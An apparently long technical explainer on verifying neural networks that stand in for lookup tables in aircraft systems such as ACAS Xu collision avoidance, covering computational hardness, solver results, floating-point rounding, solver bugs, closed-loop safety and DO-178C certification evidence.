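⅔ × [max(0, A − ½) + max(0, B − ½) + max(0, C − ½)] − max(0, (A + B + C)/3 − ⅓)

If k of the three variables are true, and k is at least 1, the first part is k/3 and the second is (k − 1)/3, so the clause adds 1/3. If none is true, it adds nothing. A formula with m clauses therefore gives an output of m/3 only when every clause holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot give a higher output, because rounding them all to 0 or 1 never lowers it. A method that could always decide quickly whether this network's output reaches m/3 could also decide quickly whether the formula has a solution.

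Soltanalian's result of July 2026 rules out a guarantee that exact verification becomes fast on average when random noise changes these weights slightly. The simplex method has such a guarantee, although it can be very slow on specially built problems without noise. Soltanalian adds noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. He uses only formulas in which either all m clauses can hold together or at least a tenth of them always fail. The largest output is then either m/3 or at most 0.3m, so a threshold halfway between these values is about 0.0167m from each. The noise shifts the output by less than 0.009m on average, and the chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), or 0.03% for 64 clauses.

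A verifier that was fast on average after such noise would therefore still solve the original formulas, which would contradict a standard assumption about randomised algorithms. Soltanalian's theorem is about the worst networks an adversary could choose as a starting point, and he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Those worst-case networks need one input for every variable in the formula. A formula with five variables has only 32 combinations of true and false, so this construction cannot make a five-input network hard.

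One of his own numerical tests shows how much easier verification can be when a network has few inputs. The network had 3 inputs and 32 neurons in a single hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off along a plane in the input space, and the box of permitted inputs adds six faces, for a total of 38 planes. The output is linear between these planes, so its largest value must occur where three of them meet. A program can check all 8,436 ways to choose three of the 38 planes, which is far fewer than the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) on-off combinations of the neurons.

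The same calculation for 50 neurons and 5 inputs gives about 5.5 million points to try, which is still practical. With 20 inputs it gives 5 × 10¹⁹.

### Few inputs, many layers

Deeper networks have more regions. Suppose a network has d inputs and L layers, counting the output layer, with n neurons in each of the L − 1 hidden layers. The neurons of the first hidden layer cut the domain into at most about nᵈ regions. Within each of these, the second hidden layer can make another nᵈ, and so on, so the number of regions in which the network is linear is at most about

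n^((L−1)d)

The simplest complete algorithm visits every region where the network is linear and solves a linear problem in each. An early ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 7 layers, 6 of them hidden layers of 50 neurons. Allowing 50⁵ regions per hidden layer gives a bound of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. A more careful count allows 2.37 million regions per layer, which lowers the bound to about 10³⁸, still too many to visit.

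The number of inputs, d, multiplies the exponent, and for a long time nobody knew whether a better algorithm could avoid this. With five inputs, even a large fixed factor in the running time would be tolerable if the time then grew only mildly with the size of the network. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that no such algorithm exists under a standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time to solve the logical formulas above must grow exponentially with the number of variables. If it is true, then at any fixed depth the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d, and visiting every region is essentially the best general method. The result leaves room for a smaller constant in the exponent, which would matter in practice. With n = 50, n⁵ is about 312 million, while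 n^2.5 is about 18,000.

Depth is a separate source of difficulty. Froese and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard with a single input if the number of layers can grow. A small example makes this plausible. Two neurons can compute

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5)

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Feeding the output into another copy of the same layer doubles the number of straight pieces. After 30 layers, 60 neurons produce 2³⁰, or about a billion, pieces from one input, which is exactly what the formula above allows.

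A sweep avoids this difficulty on a real computer because the input can take only finitely many values, whereas in the theory it can have unlimited digits. The sweep's running time is proportional to the number of layers, regardless of how many pieces the network has.

The hardness also affects the method that bounds the error between evaluated points, which depends on a good Lipschitz constant. For a network with two hidden layers, even estimating this constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. A smaller domain is no general remedy either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, had already shown that verification is hard for one hidden layer and one output over any domain that contains a small open region, and every box does. (In both papers, "hard" describes how the time grows over all possible networks, and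 a particular network may still be easy.)

### What solvers manage in practice

The leading solvers now settle every standard ACAS Xu query in under two minutes, although checking 10⁵¹ regions at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10³⁴ years. They are this fast because most neurons stay either on or off throughout a small box of inputs. If only 10 of the 300 neurons could be either on or off within the box, at most 1,024 combinations remain to be checked.

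The worst-case formula predicts even relative times poorly. The bound on the number of regions is about 10²⁷ times higher for Jia and Rinard's large network than for their small one, but the solver ReluVal took only 275 times as long on the large network. The time still rose much faster than the number of neurons, which less than tripled.

How large a network a solver can handle depends above all on how much of the domain it has to cover. These are some of the experiments already described, with the Christensen and colleagues sweep for comparison:

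| Experiment | Inputs | Neurons per network | Region checked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS sweep | 4 | 500 | Every grid state | Not reported separately |
| ACAS Xu, Damour and colleagues | 3 (speeds fixed) | 300 | Whole domain, in 304,000 boxes | Two to three days |
| Lorenz system, *Certified Neural Approximations* | 3 | 640, against 5,120 | Whole domain, in 3.5 million boxes | 89 hours |
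| ACAS Xu properties, 2026 competition | 5 | 300 | The part of the domain each property covers | Under 116 seconds per query |
| Boeing landing network | 8 | 256 | Around one situation | Under a second per query |
| Boeing image classifier | An image | About 100,000 | Around one image | 40 minutes to over two hours |

The checks in the last two rows cover too little of the domain to count as progress towards covering all of it. With 8 inputs, a neighbourhood that extends 1% of each input's range either side of a situation fills 0.02⁸, or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the domain. A hundred such checks cover less than one part in 300 billion.

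A proof of a selected property can cover much more of the input space than this and still miss a fault elsewhere. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) reports using the solver Marabou to check another Boeing collision avoidance network. The aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended. Cofer lists coverage of the input space as an open question for this work.

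Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of solvers for collision avoidance, which concluded that no tool was both complete and scalable. The 2026 competition results make that conclusion partly out of date for networks the size of the ACAS Xu prototypes. It still seems right for a full comparison with the table, since more than two million ACAS Xu boxes remained unproved in Pagetti's results.

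### The remaining-life network

ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace published in April 2023, used a network with too many inputs to cover as its test case. This deep convolutional network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

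A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights repeatedly along its input. Here the input is a time window of condition indicators, which measure a bearing's wear. Each indicator at each time step is a separate input dimension, so ten indicators over 20 steps, for example, would make 200 dimensions. Halving the range of each dimension once would divide the input space into 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, boxes.

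There is also no table to match. The developers train on records of bearings that wore out, and no one has a formula that gives the correct remaining life for an arbitrary set of readings. The team therefore checked properties that any sensible estimator should have:

- Stability: a small change in the readings should cause only a small change in the estimate.
- Robustness: the network should behave acceptably near the limits of its operating domain.
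- Monotonicity: as an indicator of wear moves steadily in one direction, the estimate should move the right way.

Ideally, these properties would hold over the whole domain. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each global property with a set of local ones around the points of the test set. They wrote these as linear constraints and checked them in two steps. First, they used abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval arithmetic and zonotopes, which can prove that a property holds around a point. Then they used simulation-based falsification, which runs the network on many inputs to look for a violation. If the first step finds no proof and the second finds no counterexample, the result remains undecided.

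Kirov and colleagues conclude that the approach can be applied to such a network. But its guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of the test points, so it shares much of a test set's weakness. If the recorded bearings never wore out in a certain way, no local property covers that kind of wear. The researchers leave to future work both the evidence that local checks can stand in for global ones and a bound on the error this introduces.

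In its summary, EASA counts the demonstration as concrete evidence that formal methods can help to verify stability, robustness and intended behaviour. But it names scalability as the main challenge and calls for more research on networks with many inputs. Some engineers would use statistical certification for a network like this one.

Cofer thinks developers could already support the most critical functions, up to level A, if the network has a small number of well-defined numerical inputs with upper and lower limits. His examples of simple operating domains include fuel measurement and ACAS Xu. For some of these systems, he suggests simply testing the input domain at high resolution. He excludes images and expects that complex networks cannot yet meet the requirements.

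### Designing the network to be checked

The number of inputs matters most, so designers try to remove some before training, usually by training one network for each value of a discrete input. The HCAS networks then have three inputs each, and the VCAS networks, which are split only by the previous advisory, have four.

Splitting one network into several helps a method that covers continuous regions, because the method no longer has to cover values that cannot occur, such as a previous advisory halfway between left and right. At 234 cells per input, one ACAS Xu network with all seven inputs would need 234⁷ cells, while 45 networks with five inputs need 45 × 234⁵, about 1,200 times fewer. Splitting does not shorten a sweep, because the total number of states stays the same. Each network also has a simpler function to learn and can be smaller, but the output jumps whenever the system switches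 networks.

Some functions can be split into factors with fewer inputs. The mass of fuel in a tank, for example, is its volume times its density. The volume depends on the height of the fuel and two tilt angles, while the density depends on other quantities such as temperature. If a function of five inputs is the product of a function of three inputs and a function of the other two, checking the factors separately takes 234³ + 234², or about 12.9 million, cells instead of 702 billion. The engineer then has to divide the tolerance between the factors, because an error in either affects the product.

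A network can also have more inputs than the domain has dimensions. Christensen and colleagues suspect that HCAS networks make extra errors where each angle wraps around from 180 to −180 degrees. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which would give the networks five inputs but only three quantities that vary independently. A solver given separate limits for each sine and cosine would waste time on pairs that no angle can produce. It is better to divide the angles into small intervals and compute limits on the sine and cosine for each interval.

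Another option is to use a smaller network, though it will usually make more errors. By the worst-case formula, doubling the width of an ACAS Xu network multiplies the bound on its number of regions by 2³⁰, or about a billion. Adding one more layer of 50 neurons multiplies it by about 312 million.

Some architectures are easier to check than others of the same size. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives algorithms for two of them whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, as long as the number of inputs is fixed. The first is a network with one hidden layer, whose regions a program can list directly from the weights. The second is the two-level lattice network, which computes several linear functions, takes the minimum over various groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minimums. The x² network has a very simple form of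 this kind:

N(x) = max(0.5x, 1.5x − 0.5)

The output can change from one linear function to another only where the two are equal, here at x = 0.5. With 50 linear functions there are 1,225 pairs, so there are at most 1,225 surfaces where two functions are equal. For two inputs, these surfaces divide the input space into at most about 750,000 regions, and checking each one takes only a small linear problem. For five inputs, the limit is about 2 × 10¹³ regions. It grows polynomially with the number of neurons, but checking that many regions would still be slow.

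A lattice network may also need to be far larger than the network it replaces. The 60-neuron network built from T(x) has about a billion different linear pieces, and a lattice version would have to store a linear function for each. *Bounding the Complexity* acknowledges this trade-off, and its result measures difficulty by the size of the network rather than by what the network can represent.

Convex networks are easier still when there are few inputs. The largest output of a convex function over a box is always at a corner, so with five inputs, evaluating the network at the 32 corners finds it exactly. Finding the smallest output takes one linear program. Froese and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for one version of the Lipschitz constant of such networks. But few of the functions these networks would replace are convex. A fuel tank's height-volume curve can bend either way,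 and so can the score of an advisory.

### Full-scale ACAS X

HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the systems that would fly. HCAS fixes both aircraft speeds at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per second). HCAS covers distances up to 56,000 feet, compared with about 85,000 in the standard. VCAS covers vertical speeds up to 6,000 feet per minute instead of 10,000. Both systems record the previous advisory in less detail than the standards do.

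Christensen and colleagues estimate the size of the full problem using steps comparable to those of the open-source tables:

| System | States per network now | Estimated states per partition at full scale | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS, for ACAS Xu | 53,792 | 1.2 billion | About 22,000 times |
| VCAS, for ACAS Xa | 4,053,465 | 130 million | About 32 times |

(ACAS Xa is the version for crewed aircraft, and a partition is the part of the table that one network replaces.)

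A sweep could still cover an input space of this size. At 0.45 microseconds per evaluation, 1.2 billion states take nine minutes, and 40 partitions of that size take six hours. On a flight computer that needs a millisecond per evaluation, the 40 partitions would take about a year and a half, so the engineer would want to divide them among several identical computers.

Memory is a harder constraint. If the networks were wrong on 0.35% of the states, as in HCAS, each partition would need about 4.2 million stored corrections. With five four-byte inputs and a one-byte advisory, a correction takes 21 bytes, so 40 partitions would need about 3.5 GB. Numbering the states and storing a four-byte number in place of the five inputs would reduce this to 0.84 GB, still more than the 512 MB in the GE Aerospace flight management computer. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their results as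 a size estimate for a certified system.

The estimate for ACAS Xu depends heavily on how finely the table divides the speeds. If the two speeds caused the whole increase, each would have about 150 values, in steps of roughly 7 feet per second. The table that Julian and colleagues compressed was coarser, with about 2.7 million points per network, or 1/450 of the new estimate. At the same error rate, corrections for all 45 of its networks would take only about 9 MB. A safety net for the full system may therefore fit on the aircraft only if the designers can justify a coarse enough speed grid.

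## What the proof does not cover

A solver's proof that the network matches the reference function over the whole input domain does not guarantee a safe flight. The flight computer may round numbers that the solver treated as exact, the solver may have a bug, or the reference function may itself be wrong. A series of individually correct outputs can also lead to a dangerous flight.

### Rounded arithmetic

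The order in which a computer adds rounded numbers can decide which advisory wins. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and scores a left turn as 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 and a right turn as 0.5. The exact left score is 0.8, so the system should advise left. If the computer adds the terms in the order written, rounding removes each 0.4, the left score becomes 0, and the system advises right. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the left score becomes 1 and the system advises left.

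- Adding from left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100. The second 0.4 disappears in the same way, and subtracting 100 leaves 0. The system advises right.
- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, and subtracting 100 leaves 1. The system advises left.

A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so its rounding errors are much smaller, but they can still make a proved statement false. In exact arithmetic, the x² network's largest error is equal to the tolerance of 0.0625. The next 32-bit number above 0.75 is 0.75 + 2⁻²⁴. For this input, the network's output falls halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it up by 2⁻²⁵. The error becomes about 0.06250003, which exceeds the tolerance.

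Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver, to prove that no small change to an image would change its class. They then attacked the proof in three steps:

1. They dimmed the image until the solver could only just prove the property.
2. They used the solver to find the permitted image on which the correct class had the smallest lead.
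3. They changed the pixels of that image by tiny random amounts, at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ at a time, until the class changed.

Researchers tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the solver had wrongly ruled out, and in 18 of these the image from the second step was already misclassified. One implementation, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, failed for 32 of the 64 images, while ordinary matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor failed for eight.

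These networks do more arithmetic than a typical table replacement, and the researchers chose inputs where the property barely held. But a proof over the whole input space has to cover such inputs too.

The simplest remedy is to leave a margin for rounding. If rounding never changes the output by more than μ, proving the requirement with a tolerance of ε − μ is enough. For the x² network in 32-bit arithmetic, μ is 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. With a tolerance of 0.07, the margin is 0.0075, about 250,000 times μ.

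Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the margin. They built a network whose weights magnify tiny rounding errors until the scores change by whole units. The margin therefore has to be a calculated bound on the rounding errors in both the solver and the flight code, given the code's order of operations. Some solvers handle part of this by always rounding their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up.

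### Verifying the code or using integers

Another remedy is to verify the program itself, using tools that model each 32-bit operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each contains a property to verify. The tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

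| Tool | Correct | False alarms | Failures declared safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

PeSCo made the most dangerous errors, declaring ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, solved the most programs without a wrong answer. Its later versions did not improve steadily. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong.

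One group of 96 programs closely resembles table replacement, comparing single-input networks with a polynomial over a short interval. ESBMC solved only 6 of them. The researchers knew the right answers because they had run each network on every 32-bit input in its range. For a network with few possible inputs, a grid sweep on the deployed code is therefore the better way to account for rounding.

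The benchmark's simplest programs test activation functions, and 13 of the 57 properties one would expect of these functions fail in 32-bit arithmetic. For example, the formula for SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises, but its 32-bit result drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. The one-sided guarantee from majoring points relies on an activation function that never decreases, so an engineer using that method has to check the function's code as well as its formula.

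Integer arithmetic removes the rounding problem at its source, because sums of whole numbers are exact in any order. Suppose the input of the x² network is a whole number k from 0 to 1,000, which stands for x = k/1,000. The program can then compute

M = k + 2 max(0, k − 500)

and the network's output is M/2,000. For k = 750 this gives M = 1,250, or 0.625, on any computer.

Larger networks need more care in integer arithmetic. With 8-bit weights and inputs, a neuron that adds 50 products gets a sum of at most about 820,000, which fits easily into a 32-bit integer. But the program usually has to scale this sum down before the next layer, and the verifier must model that step exactly. Rounding the weights to integers also changes the network, so the engineer has to compare the integer version with the reference function. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied verification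 much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

### Errors in the verifier

A solver can have bugs even when its algorithm is sound. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with planted counterexamples, which exposed bugs in three established solvers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a software library, whose developers have since fixed the bug. The 2025 solver competition included these networks as a test category. Kaulen and colleagues note that every property in that category is false, so an answer of "proved" probably means that the solver has a bug.

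In the 2026 competition, a wrong answer cost 150 points and a correct one earned 10. Ladner and colleagues counted these wrong answers, including reported violations without a counterexample:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had no known errors. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall, and its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code. The true number of errors could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and notice a wrongly reported proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

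Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges could count both as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed program. If that output violates the property only when they allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property.

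An engineer can reduce the risk from solver bugs by running a second solver. If the two disagree, one of them has reported a counterexample, and running the network on that input shows which solver is wrong. *DelBugV* (2023) describes this test and points out that bugs are easier to trace when they also occur on small networks. The two solvers should share as little code as possible, since a bug in a shared library can affect both.

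When both solvers report a proof, there is no input to run. The solver can instead record its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. Take the earlier question of whether the x² network can output at least 0.9 when x is at most 0.9. The record needs only two cases:

- If the second neuron is on, N = 1.5x − 0.5. Multiplying x ≤ 0.9 by 1.5 and subtracting 0.5 gives N ≤ 0.85.
- If the neuron is off, N = 0.5x and x ≤ 0.5. Multiplying by 0.5 gives N ≤ 0.25.

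The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and both contradict N ≥ 0.9. It doesn't have to search for the split or the multipliers 1.5 and 0.5, and it can calculate with exact fractions. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist for every set of linear conditions with no solution. If a bug in the solver produces a false proof, a correct checker will reject it. The engineer still has to trust the checker and the translation of the network into linear conditions. The result also still applies to real numbers, not to the rounded arithmetic on the aircraft.

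Such checking is not yet routine. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers from 2022 to 2026 on producing these proofs, one of which also covers checking them. The 2026 competition did not require proofs, and its organisers call requiring them a longer-term goal. The proofs can also be long. The check for the Lorenz system covers 3.5 million boxes, and a proof for it would need at least one set of multipliers for each box.

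### Faults in the reference function

The reference function may be unsafe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) reports that earlier researchers had shown the original proposal for ACAS X to be unsafe. A network that matched it exactly would have had the same fault.

Engineers can look for faults in the table before they train a network. If the table uses nearest-point lookup, they don't need a solver, because a program can check every entry against a property, such as one that comes from the physics of the encounter.

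If the table fails the check, the engineer should correct it before training and verification. Otherwise, the comparison will report an error wherever the network improves on the table. Retraining the network without correcting the table may not work. In *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, a master's thesis on HCAS, Muraro retrains networks on counterexamples after changing each output just enough to satisfy the property. If the faulty table entries stay in the data, the network then has to fit contradictory outputs. Muraro also warns that if no data point falls in the region the property covers, training only on the original data may never produce a network that satisfies it.

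The table may also cover too small a domain. Clipping an input to the permitted range does not make the output right for the real input. ACAS Xu instead reports "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is more than 60,760 feet away. Bak and Tran found an encounter in which the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within this distance, but the aircraft it was guiding was flying too slowly to avoid a near mid-air collision. They suggest extending the range so that the turn can start earlier, or adding a "do not turn" advisory. A network that has to match the existing table exactly could not include either change.

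### From one response to a whole flight

The proof checks each advisory separately, but collision avoidance depends on a sequence of them. Suppose the property is that the system advises a turn whenever an intruder approaches head-on. A network that alternates between left and right every second satisfies this property each time, but the aircraft flies almost straight ahead. To rule this out, the analysis has to include the aircraft's motion. Researchers call this closed-loop verification, because each advisory changes the next input.

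Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude into 1,267,200 small sets, according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation was changing. For each set, their program repeated these steps:

1. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory.
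2. Run the networks on the rounded states in that earlier set.
3. Keep only the states in which a network would have given that advisory.
4. Stop if no states remain, or if the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

If no states remain, no encounter can end in that set. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the program has found a complete path to a collision for the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter with the original networks, and when the aircraft did not collide, they halved the rounding steps and searched again.

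One of the collisions Bak and Tran found was a tail chase. The system's aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turned it back into it. In another encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which they think probably caused the switch.

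Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It assumes ideal sensors and an intruder that flies straight, and it checks for collisions only once a second. An intruder that closes at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the whole 500-foot circle between two checks. They say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

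The results don't show whether compression caused these collisions, because the original table was not analysed and might have caused them too.

### A safe envelope for vertical avoidance

Teuber and colleagues reduced the whole flight to a question about single responses. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. For a car following another car, the envelope might always permit full braking, but permit acceleration only if the driver could still stop in time. A separate mathematical proof shows that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for an unlimited time. The remaining requirement for the network is

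for every state x in the invariant, N(x) is an action that the envelope permits in x

The invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves as long as it takes only permitted actions.

The work on vertical collision avoidance used an existing envelope that comes with a proof. The envelope's conditions contain squares and products, because the height an aircraft gains while accelerating depends on the square of the time. A second method, Mosaic, makes the conditions linear by enclosing the curved limits between straight ones, and divides the inputs into regions for an ordinary solver. If the solver reports a violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is exactly linear and checks the original curved conditions there. This removes false alarms caused by the approximation, so the method remains complete. Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, while a naive rewriting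 of the conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion.

The VCAS networks they checked have six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The check covered intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds until a possible collision. It ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. There is one network for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Unsafe regions |
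|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 hours | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 hours | 5,259 |
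| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 hours | 7,846 |

In one unsafe case, the network issued an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then one to descend at that rate. A near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The two safe results depend on the intruder flying level. In a partial search with climbing and descending intruders, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for those two networks too.

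### When the table's safety carries over

If engineers have already proved that the table is safe in closed loop, the proof can also apply to a network that matches it. Two programs that give the same advisory in every state produce the same flight, so engineers don't need to analyse the aircraft's motion again. The match has to cover every state the aircraft can reach, including those between grid points, with the same rounding rule and the same switching between networks. The network must also respond as quickly as the table, since a late advisory changes the flight.

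If the network matches the table only to within a tolerance ε, it may select any advisory that the table scores within 2ε of the best. The proof still applies to the network if a further check shows that the envelope permits all of these advisories. If the network and the table disagree only in certain regions, the engineer can check the network against the envelope in those regions alone.

Proving that a network matches the table it replaces does not prove that the table is safe. Julian and colleagues estimated the collision risk of the ACAS Xu table only by simulation. A perfect copy would have the same estimated risk under the same conditions, but there would still be no proof that it avoids every collision.

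## Using the result as certification evidence

To fly the network, its maker needs approval from a certification authority: EASA in the European Union, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The maker, called the applicant, agrees with the authority in advance which evidence will meet which objective. A whole-domain result can support one precise claim. For a fuel gauge, it might read:

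For every combination of inputs within the stated limits, version 3.1 of the software, running on this computer, gives a fuel mass within 10 kg of the value from version 7 of the table.

A sweep on the flight computer can support the whole claim. A solver's proof in exact arithmetic doesn't cover the "running on this computer" part, so the applicant has to add a margin for rounding and run tests. Neither method shows that the table is right, which needs separate evidence.

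### Tests under DO-178C

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that both authorities accept for airborne software. It sets between 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A, and largely leaves the techniques to the developers. They write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and write and compile the code. From level C upwards, they must trace each step to the one before. They also test the compiled program against its requirements, with normal and abnormal inputs.

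A trained network breaks this chain because no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight implements. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) avoid this problem at level D by treating training as part of the system design and giving the frozen network to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the untraceable weights violate none. The high-level requirements are ordinary text, and ordinary tests cover them. On this argument, a level D network can meet every applicable objective with standard methods and no proof.

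The argument no longer holds at level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements begin to apply. A network with a reference function has an advantage over most others there, because its developers can write a single requirement that specifies the permitted output for every input and trace the whole network to it. Christensen and colleagues make such an argument for the ACAS Xu safety net in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its evidence. They treat the table as the formal specification, so exact agreement with it amounts to exhaustive requirements-based verification. It is still unclear whether an authority would accept the network as one traceable unit.

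DO-178C lets developers keep data such as configuration tables in a separate file if they verify all the program behaviour that results from its contents. Dmitriev and colleagues rejected this option for neural network weights because they considered such verification impossible for a large network. A whole-domain comparison might also make the option workable for a small network with rounded inputs, since a grid sweep is almost exactly the verification required.

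### Why code coverage says little

From level C upwards, developers must also measure how much of the code their tests execute. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition can independently change the outcome of its decision. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

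A network's behaviour depends much more on its stored numbers than on its branches. The code for the x² network can be a loop over the neurons containing a single comparison with zero. At x = 0.25 the first neuron is on and the second is off, so one test there executes every statement and produces both outcomes of the comparison. Adding the three neurons that cause the spike near x = 0.11 changes only the stored numbers, so the same test still gives full coverage even though the error at 0.11 is about 1.04.

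Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one random input achieved 100% code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer likewise say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that code coverage measures lose their discriminatory power for neural networks. Writing each neuron as separate code would help only slightly. Tests would then have to turn each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network on and off, which makes 600 outcomes, while the upper bound on the network's number of linear regions is about 10³⁸.

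A whole-domain comparison is better at finding unintended behaviour, because any output outside the tolerance appears as a disagreement. It does not find code that never runs, so the applicant must also measure coverage wherever the software level requires it.

### Proofs and the tools that produce them

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows a proof to replace tests for many objectives, on three conditions:

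- The notation has a precise, mathematically defined meaning. The first version of VNN-LIB, with its incompatible variants, would have been hard to defend here.
- The method is sound, and the applicant can justify this.
- The applicant states and justifies every assumption, including the input limits and the arithmetic.

The last condition is hardest to meet with solvers that treat the network's numbers as exact, because the applicant then has to account for rounding separately.

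Where proofs replace tests, DO-333 also replaces structural coverage with other checks. One check is that the requirements are complete, meaning they specify an output for every input condition. A requirement to match a table passes this check almost by definition, but the ten standard ACAS Xu properties fail it. Some tests are still needed, because a proof about a model of the program cannot show that the compiled program works on the target computer.

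A grid sweep is a test, so it doesn't need DO-333. DO-178C lists exhaustive input testing as an alternative method for simple, isolated software with bounded inputs. The applicant has to define the complete set of valid inputs and show that nothing else can influence the function. If the authority agrees, the sweep can then replace other verification work.

The tools need attention too. DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. DO-178C assigns a tool qualification level (TQL), from 1, the strictest, to 5:

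| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The training program belongs in the first row, and qualifying a machine-learning library to TQL-1 would be very difficult. But a tool needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output. The whole-domain comparison verifies the trained network, so the applicant can argue that the training program does not need qualification. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified.

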